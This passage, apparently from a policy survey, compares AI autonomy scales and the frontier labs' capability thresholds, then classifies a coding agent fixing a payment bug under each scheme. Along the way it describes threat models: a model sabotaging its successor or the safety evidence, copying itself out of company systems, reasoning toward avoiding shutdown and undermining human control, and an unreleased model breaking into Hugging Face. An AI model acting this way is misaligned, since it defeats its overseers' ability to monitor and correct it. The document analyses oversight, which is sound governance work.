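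One unusually good model would not be enough to meet the threshold. The company compares the new rate with the rate it would have expected without significant AI contributions, and with the fastest such rate it has seen over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration.

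Anthropic has revised this definition twice. The February version referred to compressing two years of progress from the 2018–2024 period into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. The April version ruled out this reading. The July version dealt with a harder case, in which easy discoveries run out and progress would have fallen to half its old rate, but AI tools restore the old rate. AI has then doubled the rate compared with progress without AI, yet progress is no faster than before.

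Anthropic decided that this does not count, because it wants the threshold to catch the beginning of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend may just continue. The decision is reasonable for that purpose, but it makes the threshold a poor guide to how much people still understand or supervise. In the example, half the progress depends on AI, and the human researchers might understand how their own models work much less well than they used to. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

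Anthropic's plan at this threshold includes ambitious security research, central logs of all critical AI development, with AI searching them for problems, and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. It would also publish risk reports that at least one outside expert has reviewed. Most of these are goals, but a model past the threshold also brings two conditional commitments to delay:

- If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
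- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match their overall reduction of risk, and will delay if it needs to.

Neither commitment applies in a close race with a careless competitor. The company says it would still strongly consider a pause, but it has not promised one.

### A threshold that depends on reliance and access

Anthropic lists its thresholds under the heading "capability or usage threshold", and its threshold for misaligned systems, meaning those that pursue goals their developers did not intend, depends on both. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. A system crosses the threshold if this combination makes it plausible that the system could commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially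 raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

A travel company might use a model to answer questions about luggage, while an AI company might use the same model to write training code for its next model, run the safety tests and summarise the results for the people who decide on release. The model has the same abilities in both places, but only at the AI company could it tamper with its successor or with the evidence about that successor's safety. Anthropic expects the threshold to matter first inside major AI companies, and later perhaps in governments.

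At this threshold, Anthropic commits to describing in its Risk Reports its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the overall risk. It recommends that any developer make a strong argument that its systems will not commit such sabotage. Early on, the argument can rest mostly on what the models cannot do. Later, it would need some combination of restricted access, code review, monitoring, and evidence that the models are not inclined to deceive people.

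This is the Anthropic threshold closest to a human factors level, because a manager can bring a system back below it by taking away access. But it has no ranks, and two reviewers could easily disagree about when people rely on a system "highly". It also applies equally whether a person reads every change the system makes or the changes go straight into the code, though that difference would affect whether sabotage is plausible.

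What a Risk Report must cover also depends on how models are used. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months. They cover all its public models, and any internal model that it judges could pose misalignment or automated-research risks significantly greater than those in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any internal model that Anthropic is deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research. A model can therefore become subject to the rule when Anthropic starts using it for such research, even without being retrained. The policy does not define "fully autonomous", so it is unclear whether a model that asks a researcher for approval once a week would qualify.

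### OpenAI's autonomy category

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had a category called "model autonomy", with four levels.

| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Take single actions on explicit instruction |
| Medium | Reliably chain varied actions together and acquire resources, such as by completing a paid online job, or carry out well-specified coding tasks in a small, simple codebase |
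| High | Carry out open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks in a real production codebase that would be a significant step toward self-improvement |
| Critical | Survive and replicate profitably with minimal instruction, or copy itself out of the company's systems under current security, or do AI research fully autonomously |

OpenAI scored each model before and after applying safeguards. It could release a model only if the second score was Medium or lower, and continue developing it only if that score was High or lower. The scheme therefore did not rank models by ability alone, because safeguards could bring a very capable model within the limits for release. The "copy itself" criterion for the Critical level depends on the company's security as well as the model, so OpenAI could have stopped a model from meeting it by improving that security.

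The category also combined different abilities into one rating, much as Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels combine control with reporting. A model that could run a small business but not do research could be rated Critical, and so could a model that excelled at research but had no way to earn money, even though the two would need different safeguards.

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported on a separate scale that OpenAI executives had shown to staff. Its five stages are chatbots, "reasoners" that solve problems as well as people, agents that can take actions, "innovators" that help with invention, and AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. The company placed itself at the first stage and close to the second. The stages measure progress toward more capable AI and trigger no safeguards. Agents are two stages above chatbots, whereas the Preparedness Framework included simple actions at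 its lowest level.

### From autonomy to self-improvement

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split model autonomy into three parts. AI self-improvement became a "tracked category", one of three areas with thresholds that trigger safeguards. Long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction) and autonomous replication became "research categories", which the company studies but has not yet set thresholds for. OpenAI said that the threat models for these two were not mature enough. It considered self-improvement a distinct and possibly irreversible risk, and had separate tests for it.

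OpenAI also dropped the low and medium levels because they had played no part in its decisions. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development.

For self-improvement, a model reaches High if its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The specific safeguard at this level is tighter security. A model reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is four weeks, which implies that equivalent progress took about twenty weeks in 2024.

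OpenAI's speed threshold is far higher than Anthropic's doubling. If effective scale ordinarily grows ninefold in a year, two years of progress in one would be an 81-fold increase (9²), and five years in one would be about 59,000-fold (9⁵). The comparison is rough, because the two companies use different baselines and OpenAI requires the faster pace for only several months. But a lab could cross Anthropic's threshold long before it crossed OpenAI's speed threshold.

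In the 2025 framework, autonomy can no longer block a release by itself, but it is still part of the argument about other risks. If a model reaches High in any tracked category, OpenAI may respond to long-range autonomy with a report on safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully. In that report, OpenAI may argue, among other claims, that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. The phrase "without human intervention" also appears in the Critical thresholds for biology and cybersecurity, where it describes a model that can complete a dangerous task alone.

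At the Critical level, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until the company had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critique, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework again before any model reached that level.

### The 2026 revision

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its upcoming Astra model might have Critical cybersecurity capability, and by 1 September it had concluded that Astra did. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model that OpenAI had placed at this level, and the company did so under its existing framework.

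In 2023 the corresponding criterion required a model to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects". The 2025 version required this only for "many hardened real-world critical systems", which is much closer to what OpenAI reported about Astra.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. The company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold, and it delayed many other Astra jobs until they could move to more secure systems. Some Astra training continued under the new controls. OpenAI wrote the safeguards during this partial halt. It could argue that development could resume once those safeguards existed, but outsiders had no earlier standard to compare them with.

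A second reason for the changes was a security incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying it would "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards throughout training and release. The new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, which is less than the "fifth of the machine" in Constantin's account.

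OpenAI had apparently not published a replacement by early December. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* organised safeguards by stage of a model's life: containment during research, close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

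Requirements tied to a stage apply whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. That could weaken the incentive to avoid finding a dangerous ability, since a developer would have to meet some requirements even if its model scored low. Developers would still need to measure ability to decide how strong the safeguards should be at each stage.

### A proposal for shared thresholds

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of shared thresholds. According to Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026), the limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grew and as people became more capable. The argument for sharing the thresholds is that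 a company that holds back alone may lose ground to less careful competitors, which is also the argument Anthropic gave for its February rewrite.

The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model, so the threshold would partly measure the human supervisor, which earlier lab thresholds rarely did. The supervisor Sheridan and Hennessy described in 1984, who saw the work only through a computer, also had difficulty monitoring it. The check would have to cover the model as well as the people and tools watching it. A model whose written reasoning is easy to follow would still fail if nobody read that reasoning, or if there was too much of it for anyone to read.

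OpenAI would use perplexity, along with other tests, to judge when a model reaches a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens each time. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

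*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers could use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Testers can compute it directly, without elicitation. But companies would have to score their models on the same text, and OpenAI published results for its own code, which its competitors presumably don't have. Perplexity also tells testers little about what a model would do if someone let it act.

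The proposal does not specify the first cutoff or the evidence a developer would need to pass the monitoring check. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news analysis, points out that these are separate judgements. A perplexity score might help decide when to examine a model more closely, but reviewers would still need a way to decide whether people can monitor it well enough.

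### Google DeepMind's capability levels

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had one for autonomy. A model would reach it if it could acquire resources on its own and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. The company dropped this level in February 2025, around when OpenAI and Anthropic were also shifting their attention from models that can replicate themselves to models that can do research.

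The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has two levels for AI research. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use has sped up AI progress substantially beyond the historical rate. It reaches the automation level if it could fully do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. "Any team" could mean at least one team or every team, and a model might cross the threshold years earlier if it means at least one. Anthropic's wording is clearer on this point because it refers to the whole research staff, but it allows the AI to cost up to five times as much.

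Two further levels concern instrumental reasoning, or working out what intermediate steps would serve a goal. For example, a model pursuing almost any goal might conclude that it should avoid being shut down. At the first level, the model understands its situation well enough, and is stealthy enough, that without extra safeguards Google DeepMind cannot rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. The company suggests having another system monitor the model's written reasoning. At the second level, this monitoring is no longer enough to rule out the risk, and the company treats the choice of further safeguards as a research problem.

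These levels rate a model relative to the methods available for monitoring it, so a better monitor could keep the same model below the second level for longer. In its September update, Google DeepMind (2025) extended the framework to future scenarios in which misaligned models might interfere with operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. It also began to review large-scale internal use of models at its advanced research levels, a practice similar to Anthropic's rule about internal research models.

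### Ability, use and effect

The thresholds depend on three kinds of fact, although all these companies describe them as being about capability. Some depend on ability, meaning what a model could do in a suitable test. Others depend on use, meaning what people rely on the model for and what they let it access. The rest depend on an effect, such as faster research. The table sorts the thresholds, including superseded ones, by their wording.

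| Threshold | Kind |
|---|---|
| Anthropic 2023: replicate and adapt without help | Ability |
| Anthropic 2025: automate entry-level research | Ability |
| Anthropic 2025: dramatically accelerate scaling | Ability, though an effect would be the clearest evidence |
| Anthropic 2026: replace all research staff | Ability, at a limited cost |
| Anthropic 2026: double the rate of progress | Effect, observed or expected |
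| Anthropic 2026: misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Use and ability |
| Anthropic 2026: reporting rule for internal autonomous research | Use |
| OpenAI 2023: four levels of model autonomy | Ability, partly dependent on security |
| OpenAI 2024: five stages | Ability |
| OpenAI 2025: High self-improvement | Effect on researchers' work |
| OpenAI 2025: Critical self-improvement | Ability (superhuman researcher) or effect (five times the speed) |
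| OpenAI 2025: long-range autonomy and autonomous replication | Ability |
| OpenAI 2025: Critical cybersecurity | Ability |
| OpenAI November 2026: whether people can monitor the model | Undefined, but dependent on both the model and its monitors |
| Google DeepMind 2024: acquire resources and run copies | Ability |
| Google DeepMind 2025: research acceleration | Effect |
| Google DeepMind 2025: research automation | Ability, at a similar cost |
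| Google DeepMind 2025: two levels of instrumental reasoning | Ability, relative to the safeguards |

Who could check a threshold, and when, depends on whether it concerns a model's abilities or how the developer's staff use it. An outside tester with access to a model can look for an ability before release but may fail to bring it out. Normally only the developer knows how its staff use a model, but it can find out at once and can end that use by withdrawing permission. Thresholds based on use are also the ones a human factors researcher would find most familiar.

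Detecting a model's effect takes no clever prompting, but the effect appears only after the model has been at work for some time. Someone then has to separate the model's contribution from those of new staff and new chips. OpenAI acknowledges the delay by calling its fivefold speed-up a "lagging indicator" and the superhuman researcher a "leading" one. Anthropic tries to avoid the delay by counting an expected doubling as well as an observed one, so its threshold could trigger in time, but only if the company's forecast is right.

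## Newer scales that rank AI agents by the user's role

Lab thresholds don't specify who approves an agent's next action once it is in use. Since 2023, researchers have written scales for AI agents that address this, usually by describing the user's role at each level. The approach comes from human factors and the SAE driving levels. But a general-purpose agent has no fixed task to divide in advance, so the newer scales rank how the agent and its user handle each request.

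### Capability unlocks a level, and people choose one

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) aims to provide a common vocabulary for progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks. Its capability scale compares a system with skilled adults. A "competent" system reaches at least the median, an "expert" one the 90th percentile and an "exceptional" one the 99th. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. The paper grades narrow systems, which do one kind of task, separately from general ones. A second scale, for autonomy, describes the AI's role.

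| Level | AI's role | How the work goes | Capability likely to unlock it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | The person does everything | None |
| 1 | Tool | The person controls the task and automates mundane parts of it | Competent narrow AI |
| 2 | Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it | Expert narrow AI or emerging AGI |
| 3 | Collaborator | The person and the AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Expert narrow AI or competent AGI |
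| 4 | Expert | The AI leads, and the person gives feedback or does subtasks | Expert AGI |
| 5 | Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

Morris and colleagues argue that greater capability "unlocks" higher levels, but that designers and users still decide which level to use. For example, they write, in a world with fully self-driving cars, people would still want manually driven cars for lessons, driving tests, pleasure, and weather in which the sensors fail.

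The claim that a capable system can work at a low level is easy to accept. The table's last column is more speculative because it gives the researchers' predictions of when people could successfully use AI in each role. A company could leave a weak model to run unattended, but Morris and colleagues also assume that a level 5 system acts as people would want without continuous oversight and consults them when it should. An unattended agent that does neither has no obvious place on the scale, because the top level combines how much freedom the AI has with how well it uses that freedom.

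Their examples can also be hard to place. They put using AI for protein folding at level 4, where the AI leads, but a biologist who submits a protein and waits for a predicted structure seems closer to level 2.

Morris and colleagues contrast their approach with older automation scales, which in their view focus on the computer and how much control a designer hands over to it. The contrast is smaller than it sounds, because Sheridan and Verplank's list also described what the person does at most levels.

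### One request, five roles

Feng and colleagues name their levels after the user's role instead of the AI's. This can cause confusion, because their level 3 "consultant" is the user, while the level 2 "consultant" in Morris and colleagues' scale is the AI. To illustrate the levels, Feng and colleagues imagine five versions of an agent handling the request about generative AI's economic impact, all with the same model, tools and computer.

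| Level | User's role | What happens | Control the user has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and offers code completions | The agent acts only when the user calls on it or approves |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The agent reads reports while the user analyses data. When the agent meets a paywall, the user decides to skip the article | The user can edit the agent's work or take over at any time |
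| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, but asks which literature to explore and checks its references with the user. The user tells it to leave out data analysis for now | The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to edit or take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent displays its plan without asking for comments and chooses the datasets. It stops when it needs a password or wants the user to confirm the report's format | The user approves or rejects, and can choose in advance which actions need approval |
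| 5 | Observer | The agent writes the whole report and works around any obstacle | The user can read the logs and switch the agent off |

The difference between levels 3 and 4 is clearest when the agent is about to write the report. A level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from it, while a level 4 agent chooses a casual document in bullet points and asks the user to approve or reject that choice.

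Feng and colleagues use the example to support their view that autonomy is a design decision. A developer could also let a weak agent run alone on a simple, well-defined job. They accept that the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, except perhaps when the agent runs in a sealed test environment or the work is so complex that a person's corrections would make it worse.

The example shows that a developer could choose among five designs, but nobody built the five versions or compared their reports. The usefulness of the level 5 report would depend on the model's ability. The definition of "user" includes other AI systems, so an agent can be at level 4 when another agent approves its actions and no person is involved. The level alone therefore doesn't establish that a human has any authority.

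A single level per agent may also be too coarse, because the same user may want different levels for different tasks. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked 448 Microsoft developers where they did and did not want AI involved, and placed the answers on a five-level scale adapted from one by Endsley and Esin Kiris. In 74% of the answers, the developer would accept, at most, AI whose work took effect only after a person approved it. The typical developer would let AI do coding and testing work subject to approval, but wanted only suggestions for design and for work such as mentoring.

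### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit evaluator, certify the highest level at which an agent can operate. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The body would run private tests and issue a certificate if the agent passed. The certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, so a developer who added a tool for editing a database would have to renew it.

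The certificates are partly a response to the lab frameworks. Under many of those frameworks, evaluators test whether a model can complete a dangerous task by itself. Suppose one agent can earn money alone, and another can do so if a user clicks "approve" once. Only the first would pass a test of unaided success, although the two pose similar risks. Certificates would let evaluators examine how much help an agent needs, which matters most if the person helping it wants to cause harm.

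To assign a level, Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation":

1. Run the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5.
2. If it falls short, let a user approve or reject actions, as at level 4, and run it again.
3. Keep adding help, one level at a time, until the agent reaches the target. The help it needed determines its level.

This procedure doesn't fit well with their claim that autonomy is separate from capability. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks alone and 85% with approvals. With the same design, it is at level 5 if the target is 50% and level 4 if the target is 80%. Putting a better model in the same software could also raise the agent's level. The test would identify an agent designed to wait for approval, since it would stall when left alone, but it would also give a low level to an agent that never waits and does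 poor work.

Organisations can already use the five levels without certificates. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) treats levels 1 and 2 as low risk, 3 and 4 as medium and 5 as high, and combines this with scores on twelve other dimensions. The top score on any dimension makes the whole system high risk. In one illustration, the user's role alone would make a decision-support system at level 1 or 2 low risk, but the system is rated high because it may handle regulated data. In another, a purchasing agent at level 3 is rated medium.

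### Scoring autonomy from the code

An agent consists of a model and the software around it, which passes text between the model, its tools and the user. That software often includes settings that limit what the agent may do. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examines these settings in ten applications that developers had built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. It scores the applications on five attributes, two on the agent's possible impact (actions and environment) and three on oversight. The last column of the table shows how many applications had lower, middle and higher autonomy on each attribute.

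| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools | Can run code, and so take arbitrary actions | 0, 2, 8 |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | An isolated container that protects the host machine | Access to the internet and the host machine | 1, 2, 7 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | Flexible, with a limit on its length | No limit | 2, 5, 3 |
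| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user | 2, 1, 7 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs | 5, 5, 0 |

The method takes few resources and avoids the danger of testing an unfamiliar agent by running it. Keeping the five scores separate also preserves information that a single level would lose. For example, the application GPT-Academic always consults its user, but it can run code with access to the host machine and has no limit on how long its agents interact. AutoTx has preset tools, runs in an isolated container and limits how long its agents interact, but it never consults anyone. Raters would rank GPT-Academic as more autonomous if they cared more about what an agent can affect, and AutoTx if they cared more about who is watching it.

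Inspecting an agent's code doesn't show what emerges only when it runs, including how it reacts to unfamiliar situations and how its users respond to it. The settings can also mislead, since one agent in an application may consult the user while it directs others that never do. Even under the setting for "always" consulting the user, an agent can continue after a delay if the developer has supplied an automatic reply. An application with the most supervised score might therefore proceed when nobody answers, which resembles level 6 of the 2000 scale, where the person has a limited time to veto. Cihon and colleagues also point out that the setting doesn't record what the user approves. The score doesn't distinguish an agent that asks before every mouse click from one that asks only after trying several search tools.

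### The case against fully autonomous agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues, all at Hugging Face, ranks agents by how much of the program's flow the model controls.

| Name | What the model controls | What people control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing: the program just displays its output | The whole program |
| Router | Which of several prepared paths to take | What happens on each path |
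| Tool call | Which prepared function to run, and with what inputs | What the functions do |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Nothing |

Mitchell and colleagues considered how each increase in autonomy would affect fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and efficiency. They concluded that greater autonomy could make agents more helpful but would increase the risks to safety, privacy and security. On security, they argue that developers control which code can run at the first four levels and can block, for example, any contact with outside parties. An agent that writes its own code could create a breach that developers hadn't foreseen. They found no clear benefit that only full autonomy provides, so they recommend building agents that leave people some control.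 They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

Mitchell and colleagues based their argument on product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news reports. They did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm.

Their table and text define full autonomy differently. The table requires only that the model create and run new code, while the text adds that it must be able to do so "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent confined to a sealed container would meet the first definition but not the second. Read literally, the table's definition might cover eight of the ten applications that Cihon and colleagues examined, including GPT-Academic, which always consults its user. The narrower definition is easier to defend, but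 it leaves open how tight the constraints must be.

In the main reply, Feng and colleagues argue that powerful capabilities need not come with high autonomy. On their view, an agent that can write and run any program may still work for an operator who approves each run, which preserves the kind of human check that mattered in 1980. Some advocates of AGI reply instead that full autonomy is part of the goal and that strong AI could offset human error. Mitchell and colleagues answer that even AGI should remain under some human control.

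Feng and colleagues' reply is persuasive against a ban on all agents that write code. It is less persuasive against the security concern, because a person can approve a program without understanding it, whereas a developer who supplies a short list of functions limits in advance the damage an agent can do. But even a short list can include a dangerous function. A multi-step agent that can't write code but can send payments from a bank account could empty the account, a danger Mitchell and colleagues themselves raise.

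*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) reaches almost the same conclusion but defines full autonomy differently. It counts an AI as fully autonomous if it can develop its own objectives and lacks responsible human oversight. A coding agent that pursues only the goals its user sets would not qualify, no matter how freely it writes code.

### How far the scales disagree

The two scales can rank the same system very differently. GPT-Academic would be at or near the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale because it can run new code. If the user does answer at every step, it would be near the bottom of Feng and colleagues' scale.

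A second example is *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which studied agents that sent email, ran shell commands (typed instructions to a computer's operating system) and managed files. It placed them at level 2 on the 0-to-5 scale that Mirsky proposed in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025). Level 3 requires an agent to decide when to hand control back to a person, and these agents could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them. Mitchell and colleagues would probably rank the same agents much higher, since an agent that composes and runs shell commands is close to writing its own code. Poor judgement about its limits keeps an agent's level low on Mirsky's scale, even though it is a reason for more concern when deciding how closely to supervise the agent.

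Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that the field has no standard way to classify agents' autonomy, and adapts the levels used for driving automation. Its levels rise from systems that can automate one task to those that can automate a range of tasks, most tasks, and finally all tasks. This approach works for driving because the standard lists the parts of the driving task, but it is unclear which tasks a rater should count for a general-purpose agent.

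The September 2026 compendium *Defining AI Agents* lists this scale alongside those of Morris and colleagues, Feng and colleagues, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD's scale has four levels: the AI only recommends, acts if a person approves, acts unless a person stops it, or acts without human involvement. They resemble a shortened version of Sheridan and Verplank's list that omits the levels that differ only in what the computer reports.

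Autonomy is one of five dimensions the compendium uses to define an agent, along with interaction with an environment, learning, pursuit of goals, and consistency over time. Companies also emphasise different things in their definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while the compendium quotes Anthropic as requiring that language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A program that follows a fixed script to file a user's expenses might satisfy OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's, so two researchers could disagree about whether to rate it at all, as well as about its level.

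The confusion affects users too. The compendium describes a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants hesitated to give an agent instructions because they didn't know how much it would do.

### Whether raters agree

Cihon and colleagues seem to have run the only published test of whether people agree when they rate the autonomy of AI agents. Three researchers scored the ten applications, and the team measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance like Cohen's kappa but allows more than two raters. Kappa was 0.64 overall, 0.67 for orchestration, 0.65 for human involvement, 0.47 for observability and 0.30 for actions. The researchers found actions hard to score partly because developers can add their own tools outside the framework.

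The low kappa for actions may exaggerate the difficulty of rating them. Eight of the ten applications received the same score, so raters would often have matched by chance. If the individual ratings were distributed like the final scores, chance agreement would be 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and a kappa of 0.30 would mean the raters matched about 78% of the time. The same calculation for orchestration, where the scores varied more, gives about 80%, so the raters may have disagreed about equally often on both. Ten applications, most of them with the same score for actions, are too few to show whether raters can tell levels apart.

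Choudhuri and colleagues report much higher agreement, with a kappa of 0.94 between two researchers who independently classified answers from 67 of the developers. But the answers were short written statements about what the developers wanted, and the researchers classified them using rules based on signs such as a demand for approval or a veto. Their version of kappa also counts close ratings as partial agreement. The result suggests that people can apply a five-level scale consistently to a sentence, which is easier than applying it to an agent with dozens of settings.

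No published test of agreement between reviewers appears to exist for the scales of Morris and colleagues, Feng and colleagues, or Mitchell and colleagues. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that different users of their framework may reach different results, but they report no test either. Under their rules, an agent at level 5 is automatically high risk, which calls for controls such as outside validation and may require board approval. An agent at level 4 can be medium risk if it has no top scores on the other dimensions, so whether an agent is examined by anyone outside the company could depend on which of the two levels a reviewer assigns.

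## One coding agent classified under each scheme

The schemes are easier to compare when they are all applied to the same job. Suppose an online shop has a test that sends one payment request twice, as happens when a customer double-clicks "Pay", and checks that the shop charges the card only once. After a software update, the shop charges the card twice and the test fails. A programmer asks a coding agent to fix the bug and release the change to the live site.

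Two repairs would make the test pass. The shop could number each request and ignore repeats of the same number. It could instead refuse any second payment of the same amount from the same card within a minute, but that would also turn away a customer who meant to buy two identical gift cards. The programmer or the agent has to choose between the two repairs.

### Four permission settings

Suppose the job takes thirty commands, the last of which releases the fix. The shop could choose any of four permission settings:

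- **It only suggests.** The agent reads the code, writes out a repair and recommends releasing it. The programmer makes the change, runs the tests and releases the fix.
- **It asks before each command.** The agent does the work, but the programmer approves or rejects all thirty commands.
- **It edits freely but asks before release.** The programmer makes one decision, on the last command.
- **It releases and reports afterwards.** The programmer approves nothing and reads a summary.

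The agent is Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on the model GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Sol as the company's model for everyday work and GPT-6.2 Astra as its model for the hardest projects. OpenAI offers both in Codex, so the shop can change the model and keep the rest of the agent.

The table's ratings against OpenAI's thresholds come from OpenAI. The other classifications are the author's, because no source rates this example under those schemes. The numbered levels come from Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 list, the four stages from Parasuraman and colleagues, and the user roles from Feng and colleagues.

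| | Only suggests | Asks before each command | Edits freely, asks before release | Releases, reports afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 level, editing the code | 4 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 1978 level, releasing the fix | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Stage: gathering information | Middle | Middle | High | High |
| Stage: analysing it | High | High | High | High |
| Stage: choosing an action | Low to middle | Middle | High for edits, middle for release | High |
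| Stage: carrying it out | Manual | High, once approved | High, once approved for release | High |
| User role | Operator (1) | Operator or collaborator (1–2) | Approver (4) | Observer (5) |
| Anthropic: automated research | Not crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Anthropic: misaligned systems | Not crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| OpenAI: cybersecurity | Critical | Critical | Critical | Critical |
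| OpenAI: self-improvement | Below High | Below High | Below High | Below High |

Editing and releasing need separate levels because the third setting treats them differently. Someone who wanted a single number for that agent would have to choose between 7 and 5. The release matters more to the shop's customers, since an edit can't affect them until it reaches the live site.

Some entries depend on design details. An agent that only suggests repairs is at level 4 if it offers one finished repair, but at level 3 if it lays out both repairs and recommends one. An agent that announced its release an hour in advance and proceeded unless the programmer objected would be at level 6, and one that left only a log for the programmer to look up would be at level 8.

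The analysis stage is highly automated in all four settings, because the agent always works out the cause of the fault. Automation of the action stage changes most between the first two settings, when the agent starts running commands itself. After that, the settings differ mainly in who chooses what to do.

The user roles are harder to assign. Feng and colleagues reserve "approver" for a user whom the agent contacts only about obstacles and consequential actions, so the role doesn't fit a programmer who approves thirty commands. They describe a capable agent that must consult its user before every action as having low autonomy. They think the "copilot" metaphor suits level 1, and they place OpenAI's Operator, a product that uses a computer on a person's behalf, at level 2. At level 5, the user is an observer who can only read logs and switch the agent off. The last setting would fall slightly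 short of that level if the programmer could still send the agent a correction in the middle of the job.

None of the four permission settings makes the user a consultant, the role at level 3. At that level, the agent asks what the user wants, for example whether customers should be able to buy two identical gift cards within a minute. Permission settings control which actions need approval, so an agent may or may not ask that question under any of them.

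Anthropic's policy covers only its own models, so those two rows apply its wording to a competitor's model. One test for Anthropic's automated-research threshold is whether a model can replace a whole research staff. Sol is very unlikely to pass, because it falls short of OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement, which requires only the help of a good assistant. The other test is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, which would not depend on how one shop releases its payment code. The threshold on misaligned systems requires access to assets whose sabotage would plausibly affect the odds of a global catastrophe, and the shop gives the agent no such access.

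### A stronger model in the same setting

Now suppose the shop keeps the third setting, in which the agent edits freely but asks before release, and changes the model. It starts with GPT-5.6 Sol, an older flagship, then moves to GPT-6.2 Sol and finally to GPT-6.2 Astra.

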